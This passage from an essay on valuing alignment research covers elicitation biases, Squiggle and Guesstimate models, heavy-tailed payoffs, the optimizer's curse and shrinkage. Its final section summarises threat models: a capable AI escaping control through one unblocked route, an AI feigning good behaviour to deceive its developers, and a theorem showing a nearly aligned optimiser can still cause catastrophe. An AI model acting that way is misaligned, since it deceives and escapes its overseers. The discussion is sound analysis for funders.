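| The five outcomes of the ladder | 6.5% | 2.9% | 3.46 | 32.46 |
| Seven outcomes, with the partial guarantee split into three, each worth 40 | 8.8% | 2.3% | 4.34 | 27.62 |
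| A separate yes-or-no question for each exceedance probability | 4.5% | 5.9% | 2.54 | 61.54 |
| The four conditional questions | 5.2% | 1.3% | 2.92 | 15.98 |

Splitting the partial guarantee into three makes it look more likely, so someone could make an agenda's partial successes look more valuable just by describing them in more detail. But the bias distorts the valuation far more at the top tier, where a small increase in probability adds a lot of expected value. The binary model is the worst in this respect, because an even split between success and failure gives success 50%.

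Asking for exceedance probabilities directly is a good remedy for the intermediate tiers. Every yes-or-no question has the same two categories, so the number of tiers no longer matters, and the bias cancels when the evaluator subtracts one answer from the next. The full goal has no higher tier to subtract, so its probability stays far too high. The conditional questions do much better because their answers lie between 1/6 and 45%, and an even split can't move them far. But Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* that the grouping of events also affects judgments of conditional probability.

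An evaluator can also measure the bias by showing different people different lists. In the table, the partial guarantee gets 6.5% when listed as one outcome of five and 8.8% when listed as three of seven. An even split would give it 20% and 42.9%. The answer rises by about a tenth as much as the even split, so the even split has a weight of 10%, and removing its effect from either answer gives the real belief of 5%. Results from real people would be much noisier, but a large gap between the two groups would still give the funder a reason not to rely on either number.

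Partition dependence persists even when a market averages the views of many traders. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) found it in a laboratory market and in a market on basketball and World Cup matches, and found signs of it in betting on horse races and economic statistics.

Splitting a category into parts can also distort the values people assign. In an experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, business students who were judging jobs gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Another group, asked about the firm's stability and personal job security separately, gave them weights of 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 in total. A funder who scores a partial guarantee on four kinds of benefit and the full goal on one could overvalue the partial guarantee in the same way.

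The list may also be incomplete. *How Many Alternatives?* argues that in many practical situations nobody can name every possible outcome in advance. The fate of ARIA's machine-learning area was one such unforeseen outcome. Adding a row for "something else" helps, but people tend to assign it too little probability. When researchers in 1978 removed some of the listed reasons why a car might not start, people moved only part of the missing probability to "all other causes" and spread the rest over the reasons still listed.

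## How do Guesstimate and Squiggle turn tiers into a distribution?

The invented example so far gives each tier one exact value, such as 1,000 units for the full goal. Few evaluators would believe such an exact number, but they might believe that a full solution would be worth between 200 and 5,000 units, depending on when it arrives and how many developers adopt it. Guesstimate and Squiggle are open-source tools that combine such ranges into a payoff distribution.

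### The two tools

Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges. In an example from Guesstimate's *Introduction*, someone estimating the number of piano tuners in Boston enters 85,000 to 150,000 pianos instead of 100,000. The program then uses the Monte Carlo method. According to Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it draws 5,000 random values for each uncertain cell. It runs the formulas on each set of draws, and the results form a distribution. To multiply two ranges, for example, it multiplies the first draw from one by the first draw from the other, then the second by the second, and so on.

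Ozzie Gooen launched Guesstimate in December 2015. In *Guesstimate* (2015), he wrote that effective altruists relied on expected values with very uncertain inputs but rarely calculated how uncertain the results were. One reason was that the software for this was mostly expensive Excel plugins and statistical packages.

Squiggle is a small programming language for the same kind of calculation. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Gooen started in 2019, created Squiggle and also maintains Guesstimate. A Squiggle model is text that reads from top to bottom. A large Guesstimate model crowds the screen with linked boxes and can be hard to follow, according to *Guesstimate*, a user's guide on LessWrong.

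Both tools still work, but QURI has stopped developing them. In June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI now has no full-time employees, but it has enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance, which covers Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, the website where people write and share Squiggle models. At the start of 2026, the newest version of Squiggle on QURI's blog was 0.10.0.

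### The example in Squiggle

This program contains the whole invented example, with a range for each tier in place of a single value.

```
component = 0.2 to 5
restricted = 1 to 25
partial = 8 to 200
full = 200 to 5000
value = mixture([0, component, restricted, partial, full], [0.60, 0.22, 0.12, 0.05, 0.01])
[mean(value), median(value), quantile(value, 0.95)]
```

The first four lines set the ranges, in units of value. The fifth line builds a mixture distribution, which describes a quantity drawn from one of several distributions, each with its own probability. The payoff has a 60% chance of being 0, a 22% chance of coming from the component range, and so on up to a 1% chance of coming from the range for the full goal. The weights are the ladder's original probabilities because exceedance probabilities would count a project again at every tier it passes. The last line returns the mean, the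 median and the 95th percentile, which the payoff has a 5% chance of exceeding.

According to Squiggle's *Dist*, the reference page for these functions, "to" does not accept zero, so the evaluator has to enter "nothing usable" in the mixture as the plain number 0. The weights are also optional. If the evaluator forgets them, Squiggle treats all five outcomes as equally likely, and the mean is about 338 units instead of 21.

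### What "200 to 5000" means

In Squiggle, "200 to 5000" is shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at 200 and its 95th at 5,000, so the value has a 90% chance of falling in that range.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The quantity is always positive, and its distribution is symmetric in ratios instead of differences. The median here is 1,000, so the value is as likely to be above 5,000 as below 200. This suits uncertainty about research, where people are more likely to disagree by a factor of five than by a fixed number of units.

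The two ends of the range determine the curve. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, then

μ = (ln 200 + ln 5,000) / 2 = 6.908

σ = (ln 5,000 − ln 200) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.978

because the 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. The median is e^μ, or 1,000. The mean, from the formula in *dist_lognormal*, a reference page for a statistics package, is

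e^(μ + σ²/2) = 1,000 × e^0.479 = 1,614

The mean is higher than the median because a value can be many thousands above the median but no more than 1,000 below it. The other three ranges also span a factor of 25, so they have the same σ, and each mean is 1.61 times its median.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Range | Median | Mean | Probability | Probability × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable | – | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
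| A component | 0.2 to 5 | 1 | 1.61 | 22% | 0.36 |
| A result in a restricted setting | 1 to 25 | 5 | 8.07 | 12% | 0.97 |
| A partial guarantee for deployed systems | 8 to 200 | 40 | 64.6 | 5% | 3.23 |
| The full goal | 200 to 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,614 | 1% | 16.14 |
| **Total** | | | | **100%** | **20.7** |

Replacing the point values with ranges raises the expected value from 12.82 to about 20.7, even though each range's median equals the old point value and nobody has learned anything new about the agenda. The increase is a correction if 1,000 was the median value of a full solution. If 1,000 was already the mean, the range for a full solution should have been about 124 to 3,098, and lowering all four ranges in the same proportion returns the expected value to 12.82.

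### The example in Guesstimate

In Guesstimate, each of the four ranges goes into its own cell. Guesstimate's *Input Types* lists three shapes for a range. The lognormal works as it does in Squiggle. The uniform makes every value in the range equally likely and excludes values outside it. The normal is a bell curve centred on the middle of the range.

The choice of distribution matters a great deal. With either a uniform or a normal distribution, the average value of the full goal would be 2,600 units, and the agenda's total would rise by 12.6 units to 33.3. That increase is far more than all the intermediate tiers contribute combined. The normal distribution would also give a full solution about a 4% chance of having a negative value.

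Guesstimate's documentation lists no mixture function, but an evaluator can build one from two more cells. One contains `=uniform(0,1)`, which Guesstimate's *Distributions* includes among the available functions, and produces a random number between 0 and 1. The other uses that number to choose a tier:

```
=DR < 0.60 ? 0 : (DR < 0.82 ? CO : (DR < 0.94 ? RE : (DR < 0.99 ? PA : FU)))
```

Guesstimate gives each cell a short code to use in formulas. Here DR stands for the random number and the other codes stand for the four tiers. The question marks and colons mean "if" and "otherwise". This notation comes from math.js, which handles the formulas, according to Guesstimate's *Functions*. If the random number is below 0.60, the payoff is 0. If it is between 0.60 and 0.82, which happens 22% of the time, the payoff is a draw from the component range. The other thresholds come from adding each tier's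 probability in turn.

### Reading the result

The median payoff is 0, since the project produces nothing usable in 60% of cases. The 95th percentile is about 25 units and the 99th about 290. The project has about a 94% chance of being worth less than the mean of 20.7, so the mean is a poor guide to what will probably happen. The full goal accounts for 78% of the mean, the same share as in the original ladder, because every tier's average has risen by the same factor.

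The ranges also let the tiers overlap. A partial guarantee has a 5% chance of being worth more than 200 units, and a full solution has a 5% chance of being worth less. A value below 200 seems right for a full solution that arrives too late for most developers to use.

The mean on the screen also contains sampling error. The payoff has a standard deviation of about 261 units, so with 5,000 random draws the standard error of the mean is

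261 / √5,000 = 3.7

Only about 50 of the 5,000 draws reach the full goal, but they supply most of the total. One run might have 43 such draws and another 57, which would typically change the mean by about 4.5 units. The means of two runs of the same model will differ by more than 5 units roughly a third of the time. If an evaluator changes an assumption and the mean goes from 18 to 23, the difference may be due to chance.

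More draws help slowly. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the mean would take about 1.6 million. It is much more efficient to average each tier separately and then apply the weights:

```
0.22 * mean(component) + 0.12 * mean(restricted) + 0.05 * mean(partial) + 0.01 * mean(full)
```

With 5,000 draws for each tier, this has a standard error of only about 0.3, because all 5,000 draws for the full goal count towards its average instead of about 50. According to its documentation, Squiggle's mixture function also adds the tiers' curves together instead of picking a tier at random for each draw. That should reduce the error similarly, although turning samples into curves loses some accuracy. Programmers who run Squiggle in their own software can change its sampling settings, as QURI's *Squiggle language* explains.

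### Where models go wrong

The weighted sum above works for calculating the mean, but it is easy to misuse. Without the word "mean", the formula `0.22 * component + 0.12 * restricted + 0.05 * partial + 0.01 * full` gives a distribution with the same average of 20.7 but the wrong shape, because every simulated project receives 22% of a component, 12% of a restricted result, 5% of a partial guarantee and 1% of a full solution. The median rises from 0 to about 15, and the project almost never yields less than 1 unit. A funder who looked only at the plot would think this agenda was a fairly safe investment.

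A subtler version of the mistake is to make a separate yes-or-no draw for each tier. This is easy in Guesstimate, where `=bernoulli(0.05)` returns 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. The mean is again correct, but some simulated projects reach two tiers at once and are assigned the full value of both, and the chance of getting nothing rises from 60% to 64.6%.

Links between inputs can affect the distribution's mean as well as its shape. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the value of a partial guarantee is the number of developers who adopt it multiplied by the benefit per developer, and the evaluator enters "1 to 25" for both.

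| How the two inputs are related | Median of the product | Mean of the product |
|---|---|---|
| One is high exactly when the other is low | 25 | 25 |
| Independent | 25 | 65 |
| They always rise and fall together | 25 | 170 |

Two separate cells with these ranges give the middle row. But if AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected, more developers might want a guarantee and each might benefit more from it, so the truth could be closer to the bottom row. The evaluator can represent this by making both cells depend on a third cell for how dangerous AI is. Links between the values of different tiers don't matter in a mixture for one project, because each simulated project gets its value from only one tier.

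People also make the opposite error and treat independent quantities as linked. Vose Software's *Common spreadsheet mistakes in risk modeling* gives the example of a company with 5,000 customers. Its analyst draws one random amount of spending and multiplies it by 5,000, as if all the customers spent the same. This gives a 3% chance that every customer spends more than $60, when the real chance is tiny. A funder with 20 independent projects like the invented one would make this mistake by multiplying the project's distribution by 20. The expected value would be right, but the model would show a 60% chance that the portfolio yields nothing, when the true figure is about 0.004%. Real alignment projects often rely on the same ideas, so the chance for an actual portfolio would lie between the two.

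A smooth curve can also look more certain than the judgments behind it. The model treats the 1% chance of the full goal as exact. Suppose the evaluator thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, so the curve for a single project stays the same, but the expected value is 6.2 units in one case and 35.2 in the other. Extra draws can't narrow that gap, so the evaluator has to run the model at both probabilities and report both results.

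### Letting a language model write the model

No published Guesstimate or Squiggle model seems to value AI safety research through a series of intermediate outcomes. Sempere, who worked at QURI, collected ranges for the value of nine AI safety grants, but each range covered a grant as a whole. One of QURI's own examples forecasts a 24% chance of a government "AGI Manhattan Project" within ten years, but it doesn't value research. An evaluator who wants a graded model of an alignment agenda will probably have to build one from scratch.

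Squiggle AI can produce a first draft. The user describes what to estimate, and a language model writes the Squiggle code, fixes it until it runs, and can then check the results for anything suspicious and add documentation. QURI built the tool partly because even subject experts often made errors when they wrote models themselves. QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI* reports that a draft at launch was usually 100 to 200 lines long, took 20 seconds to 3 minutes, and cost 10 to 35 cents. Gooen's time per model fell from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. The tool originally used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and QURI later moved it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

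At launch, QURI had not measured the quality of the drafts, and it advised users not to trust the default ranges or the main assumptions. One draft valued the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, which QURI called overconfident. Drafts also left out important considerations, and different runs of the same request often reached very different results. QURI recommends generating two to four versions and then editing them heavily. Comparing the versions also shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

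Overconfidence is a particular problem in a model like the invented example, because a range that is too narrow also lowers the expected value. If the full goal's range were 500 to 2,000 units instead of 200 to 5,000, the median would still be 1,000, but the mean would fall from 1,614 to 1,093 and the agenda's expected value would fall from 20.7 to 15.5.

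## How much of the expected value lies in the tail?

In the Squiggle model, rare outcomes at the top of the full goal's range raised the agenda's expected value. How much they contribute depends on how quickly probability falls as value rises in the tail of the distribution.

### Thin and heavy tails

A normal distribution has a thin tail. If exam scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1% of candidates average 140 and earn 1.4% of all the points.

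A lognormal distribution has a heavier tail, but each doubling of the value divides the probability of exceeding it by more than the last. In the invented range for the full goal, the chance of exceeding 1,000 is 50%, and it falls to 24% for 2,000, 8% for 4,000 and 1.7% for 8,000. These three doublings divide the probability by 2.1, 3.1 and 4.7.

In a power-law or Pareto distribution, every doubling divides the probability by the same number, however high the value. If *m* is the smallest possible value, then

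P(value > *v*) = (*m* / *v*)^α

and each doubling divides the probability by 2^α. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the top fraction *p* of outcomes holds

*p*^(1 − 1/α)

of the total value. To see why, note that the top fraction *p* starts at the value *m* × *p*^(−1/α), and that the average above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. Multiplying that average by *p* and dividing by the overall mean, *m*α/(α − 1), gives the formula.

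| Distribution | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (exam scores) | 13% | 1.4% |
| Lognormal (range for the full goal) | 38% | 9% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 32% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 68% | 46% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 81% | 66% |

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. When α is exactly 1, outcomes between 1 and 2 units add as much to the mean as outcomes between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8, and so on without end. When α is below 1, each of these ranges adds more than the one before. Any real sample has a finite average, but that average tends to keep growing as the sample gets larger.

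### Patents, start-ups and papers

Payoffs from innovation are very uneven. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight datasets and found that the top 10% of each sample captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. A companion paper by Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, estimates exponents for the upper tail from roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

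| Sample | Size | Share held by the top 10% | α in the upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent royalties at six US universities | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| German inventions with patents renewed to full term | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| US inventions with German patents renewed to full term | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Venture-backed start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
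| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, two samples | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% | 1.22 and 1.36 |

Only the drugs have exponents above 1. The other exponents, taken literally, imply an infinite mean, but a power law did not fit the whole range of any sample for which the researchers had individual values. A lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, usually fitted best. The exponents are therefore good evidence that the payoffs are skewed, but poor evidence about payoffs larger than any in the sample.

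The technology companies show how much can depend on a few cases. An investor who put $1,000 into each of the 110 would have had $534,580 at the end of 1995, with 39% of it coming from three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen). The researchers' initial search missed Microsoft, where $1,000 grew to $129,958. Including it would have raised the total by 24%.

Differences in the chance of success explain little of this skew. Earlier research on 16 companies found that 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. Scherer and colleagues simulated companies whose chances varied around these averages but whose potential profits were identical. The top 10% then earned only 24% of the profits. An evaluator who estimates each agenda's probabilities carefully but gives every success the same value will therefore miss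 most of the skew.

Citations to research papers are also uneven, though how uneven depends on the sample. *An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding* (Ó Colgáin, 2026) traced 3,243 papers to 148 Irish research grants worth €210 million and compared each paper's citations with the world average for its field, year and type. A lognormal distribution with σ = 0.933 fitted well after the least-cited 8.8% were removed. Under that curve, the top 10% of papers receive about 36% of the citations. The most cited paper had 49 times the world average, and the curve gives only about a 3% chance of such a paper in a sample of this size, so the real tail may be somewhat heavier. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that the ten most cited of 55 papers at a 2017 computing conference received 75% of the citations.

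Citations measure academic interest, which Ó Colgáin notes is only weakly related to economic and social benefits. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021) reports a direct measure of benefits for early projects in a US government fund for innovations in poor countries. The study compared the benefits of some projects that had spread widely with the cost of the whole portfolio, and found that those projects alone returned at least $17 for every dollar the fund had spent. The calculation counts every other project as worth nothing, much as the binary model does, but it still gives a useful lower bound for a portfolio with a few huge successes.

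### What carries over to alignment

The reason for expecting skewed payoffs probably applies to alignment research too. The value of an alignment result depends on how well it works, how early it arrives, how many developers adopt it and how dangerous their systems would otherwise have been. These factors multiply, and the product of many independent uncertain factors tends to follow a lognormal distribution.

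The exponents don't carry over to alignment research. Scherer and colleagues could measure them because hundreds of inventions had already earned all they would, but almost no alignment research has produced an observable final payoff. Early results may also be misleading. For the whole group of surviving technology companies, α fell from 0.96 at the end of 1987 to 0.47 eight years later, so an early evaluation would have made them look much more equal than they turned out to be.

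Patents also differ from alignment research in that two valuable patents on different products can both earn money, while a second complete solution to alignment would add little to the first. A funder therefore can't add up the full-goal values of 20 agendas as if they were 20 patents.

The comparison offers a rough check on the ladder. In the 40% of cases where the agenda produces something usable, the top tenth of outcomes hold 87% of the value, almost the same share as for the German patents. The ladder's numbers are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that a ladder whose top tier is worth 1,000 times its lowest is no more skewed than the value of some real innovations.

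Scherer and Harhoff concluded that even a large portfolio of such projects carries substantial risk. Suppose a funder backs 20 independent agendas like the invented one, and assume for simplicity that their values add up. The portfolio has an expected value of about 256 units, but there is an 82% chance that it contains no full success, and its average value is then about 57 units. Because of this risk, Scherer and Harhoff advise against judging a technology programme by its number of failures. Hits-based giving is usually defended with the same argument.

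### Where to cut the tail

A research project's results can't be worth more than everything at stake, so a power law for their value needs an upper limit. Where an evaluator sets that limit can affect whether a project looks worth funding.

The invented ladder happens to follow a power law with α = 0.5 closely. Its chance of producing at least 1 unit is 40%. Starting from that figure, the chance of at least 5 units would be 17.9% under the power law (18% in the ladder), of at least 40 units 6.3% (6%), and of at least 1,000 units 1.3% (1%). A Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 has an infinite mean, and the ladder's mean is finite only because it has no tier above 1,000 units.

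Suppose an evaluator replaces the ladder with this curve and counts any value above a cap *c* as equal to *c*. Adding up the exceedance probabilities from 0 to *c* gives

expected value = 0.4 × (2√*c* − 1)

The table compares this with two thinner tails that also start from a 40% chance of at least 1 unit.

| Cap (invented figures) | α = 0.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
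| 1,000 units | 24.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 units | 79.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 units | 799.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| No cap | Infinite | 4.4 | 0.8 |

With a cap of 1,000, the curve gives 24.9 units instead of the ladder's 12.82 mainly because it includes values between the tiers. If the project costs 50 units, a funder with α = 0.5 should reject it at a cap of 1,000 and accept it at 10,000. With α = 2, the cap makes no practical difference.

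People disagree about the right cap by far more than a factor of ten. According to Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. That implies about 10¹⁶ lives at stake, more than a million times the number of people alive today. If the cap of 1,000 units represents everyone now alive, using Bostrom's figure would multiply the expected value in the α = 0.5 column by about 1,100. David Thorstad, who writes Reflective Altruism, thinks such estimates are too high by many orders of magnitude. The disagreement is largely about how long humanity will survive and how much future people count, which research on neural networks can't settle.

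### The optimizer's curse

Even an evaluator with a sensible cap will tend to overestimate whichever project ranks highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. The highest estimate usually belongs to a project that is good, overestimated, or both.

If three projects are equally valuable and the estimates have a standard error of 10 units, the highest of the three estimates will be too high by 8.5 units on average. With 30 such projects, the average error grows to about 20 units, according to figures quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser 2011). The overestimate is smaller when the projects differ in value. If three projects are spaced 10 units apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen project by 5.4 units on average.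 Smith and Winkler originally reported this overestimate as 2.2 units because of a simulation error, which they fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because the least reliable can be too high by a larger margin. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them speculative, with estimation errors four times as large as the rest. The two groups were equally good on average, but picking the highest estimate led to a speculative charity 93% of the time. Picking the highest estimate from the more reliable group would have saved nearly twice as many lives. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* has the same worry about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are much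 less uncertain.

Heavy tails can weaken the optimizer's curse, because the best project may be so far ahead that ordinary errors don't hide it. But estimates of extreme risks can be wrong by orders of magnitude. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal simulated an evaluator ranking 100 threats whose true probabilities followed a power law. Although the estimates were typically within a factor of 100 of the truth, the evaluator overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of 60,000. This result depends heavily on the assumed errors, which titotal based on how much experts disagree. The simulation also concerns the probability of threats rather than the value of research, though a funder ranking speculative agendas has a similar problem.

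### Shrinking an estimate

The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the evaluator would have expected before looking at the details. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is a website that treats every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

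For normal distributions, Smith and Winkler's formula is

adjusted estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior

*w* = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives and a prior mean of zero. An estimate of 250 lives with a typical error of 50 has a *w* of 0.8, so it shrinks to 200. With a typical error of 200, *w* is 0.2, so the same estimate shrinks to 50.

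Karnofsky concluded from this that a larger claim can be worth less than a smaller one if its error grows with its size. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth *X*, with a standard error that is also *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. By contrast, a large enough claim can always overcome a flat discount of 99.99%, so Karnofsky considers such discounts much less cautious than they look.

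Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in the comments that estimates do need adjusting but that a normal or lognormal prior has the wrong shape for such extreme cases. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument doesn't depend on the shape. But the shape matters a great deal for extreme estimates. In *On Priors*, Dickens took an estimate of 10⁴⁰ for work on existential risk, with an error of two orders of magnitude. The estimate shrank to about 225 under a lognormal prior, but only to about 3 × 10³⁴ under a Pareto prior with α = 1.1. Dickens chose the lognormal, partly because the Pareto's implications for AI safety seemed absurd. That reason is understandable, but it means the choice of prior depended partly on an intuition about the answer.

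The spread of the prior can matter as much as its shape. Suppose, with invented figures, that the median project is worth 1 unit. A funder estimates the ambitious agenda at 12.82 units and an ordinary project at 5. All the distributions are lognormal, so the formula applies to logarithms. The error has a σ of 2 for the ambitious agenda, which means it is typically within a factor of about 7, and 0.5 for the ordinary project. If true values have a spread of τ, the adjusted mean is

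estimate^*w* × e^(τ²(1 − *w*)/2)

| Spread of true values, τ (invented) | Ambitious agenda | Ordinary project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.1 |

The funder should choose the ordinary project if τ is 1 and the ambitious agenda if τ is 2. The evidence on research payoffs doesn't settle which value is right. The Irish papers had a spread of 0.93, while the German patents' top-10% share implies a spread of about 2.5 if their values are lognormal. A funder could reach either decision, depending on which of these they use as a model for alignment research.

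Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for GiveWell, thought the adjustment was more useful for showing that a rough estimate is misleading than for calculating a better one. GiveWell still makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, according to titotal, though it does discount some individual results. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because they rest mostly on a single experiment. Alignment agendas have no experiment to base such a discount on, so a funder should at least check whether its ranking changes under two or three plausible priors.

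### What the tail does to a ladder

Cutting the full goal's probability from 1% to 0.1% raised the intermediate tiers' share of the invented ladder's value from 22% to 74%. At a probability of 1%, putting a low cap on the full goal's value also raises that share, while assigning the goal a much higher value shrinks the share to nearly zero.

| Value of the full goal (invented) | Added by the full goal | Added by intermediate tiers | Intermediate share |
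|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 units | 1,000 | 2.82 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 units | 10 | 2.82 | 22% |
| 100 units | 1 | 2.82 | 74% |

In the top row, deleting every intermediate tier would barely change the expected value, so the binary model is accurate enough. In the bottom row, an evaluator using the binary model would reject an agenda that costs 3 units, while one using the ladder would accept it.

Shrinkage has much the same effect as a low cap because it reduces large values the most. With a prior of 1 unit and a *w* of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, each tier's value becomes its square root. A component stays at 1 unit, a partial guarantee falls from 40 to 6.3, and the full goal falls from 1,000 to 31.6. The intermediate tiers then supply 72% of the total. Their real share would probably be higher, because a component's value is easier to estimate than the value of solving alignment and so needs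 less shrinkage.

A cap also changes which estimates most need checking. When the full goal is worth 100,000 units, almost all the expected value depends on that figure and its 1% probability. When the goal is worth 100 units, the partial guarantee supplies 52% of the expected value, so the evaluator's time is better spent checking whether such a guarantee is worth 40 units.

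## Is an incomplete solution to alignment worth anything?

The invented example values a partial guarantee at 40 units on the assumption that it makes advanced AI somewhat safer. Some critics would put the figure close to zero. They think alignment has a threshold payoff, which stays near zero until a solution is complete and then jumps, much as a bridge is useless until it reaches the far bank.

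### One gap is enough

If developers block nine ways for a capable AI to escape their control and miss a tenth, the AI can use the tenth. Similarly, DARPA's red team took over a quadcopter through its camera.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that alignment research has to meet a threshold to succeed. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he thinks a misaligned AI above a certain level of ability would kill everyone, so nobody would get a second attempt. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but some problems, such as an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, may appear only once systems are dangerous. He adds that stopping at a safe but weak system doesn't help, because it can't prevent another developer from soon building a stronger one. If he is right, a proof about a small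 network matters only if it helps with the first dangerous system.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into a theorem. In its simplest model, researchers make sure that an AI's values match human values in all but a fraction β of the possible states of the world. The AI then optimises for its own values without limit. If people consider no state perfect, an AI with catastrophic values can always meet this condition, unless β is so small that the values have to match exactly.

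| State | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI is right about three of the four states and still causes the crash. A junction with 20 switches would have 1,048,576 possible settings, and the AI could be right about all but one of them and still cause a crash.

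The theorem shows that such an AI could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. The result also depends on how demanding people are. If they consider 300 of 1,000 states perfect, the AI has to be wrong about at least 301 before catastrophe is guaranteed.

Unlimited optimisation is the assumption that matters most. Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to use designs such as quantilizers, which choose from a set of good-looking options instead of always taking the one that looks best. Nearly correct values are worth a great deal in a system like this. Suppose a railway AI picks at random from the best-looking 1% of a million settings, and has misjudged only one of the million. Its chance of causing the crash is then 1 in 10,000, instead of a certainty.

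Yudkowsky would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of extinction below near-certainty, and that reducing it from there to under 5% would take only slightly more work. His 50% threshold is well short of a complete solution, so a strong enough partial guarantee could meet it.

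### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's earlier fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) describes how the chance of success rises with effort. An investor in a company that makes trading drones hopes some security advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that good advice multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement leaves them at 200,000 to 1, which is still hopeless.

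The same improvement matters far more to a project with a 15% chance. Its odds of success are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176, and multiplying them by five gives 0.882. Converting back to a probability gives

0.882 / (1 + 0.882) = 47%

The chance of success, plotted against the logarithm of the odds, is an S-shaped logistic curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The next table starts at odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against and applies the fivefold improvement repeatedly.

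| Number of fivefold improvements (invented) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0005% |
| 6 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 7.2% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 9 | 66% |
| 10 | 91% |

A research group that makes one of these improvements adds 0.0004 percentage points if nobody makes any others, but 38 points if other groups make eight more. To value a partial result of this kind, an evaluator has to estimate how much other work will get done.

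By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero. He proposed scoring work by how much it raises the logarithm of the odds of survival, and called the points "dignity". Doubling the odds earns one bit whatever the starting odds, so a fivefold improvement earns 2.3 bits, and going from 1,000,000 to 1 against to even odds earns about 20. If interpretability research lets someone warn that an AI may be planning to deceive its developers, the research earns some credit even if managers ignore the warning and everyone dies. Yudkowsky said explicitly that people should not expect to survive by collecting these points.

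Log odds are a sensible way to measure progress towards a distant threshold, but they don't measure value. One bit raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, and a one-in-a-million chance to two in a million. A funder who compared projects by bits alone would treat these two gains as equally good.

### Two outcomes, many payoffs

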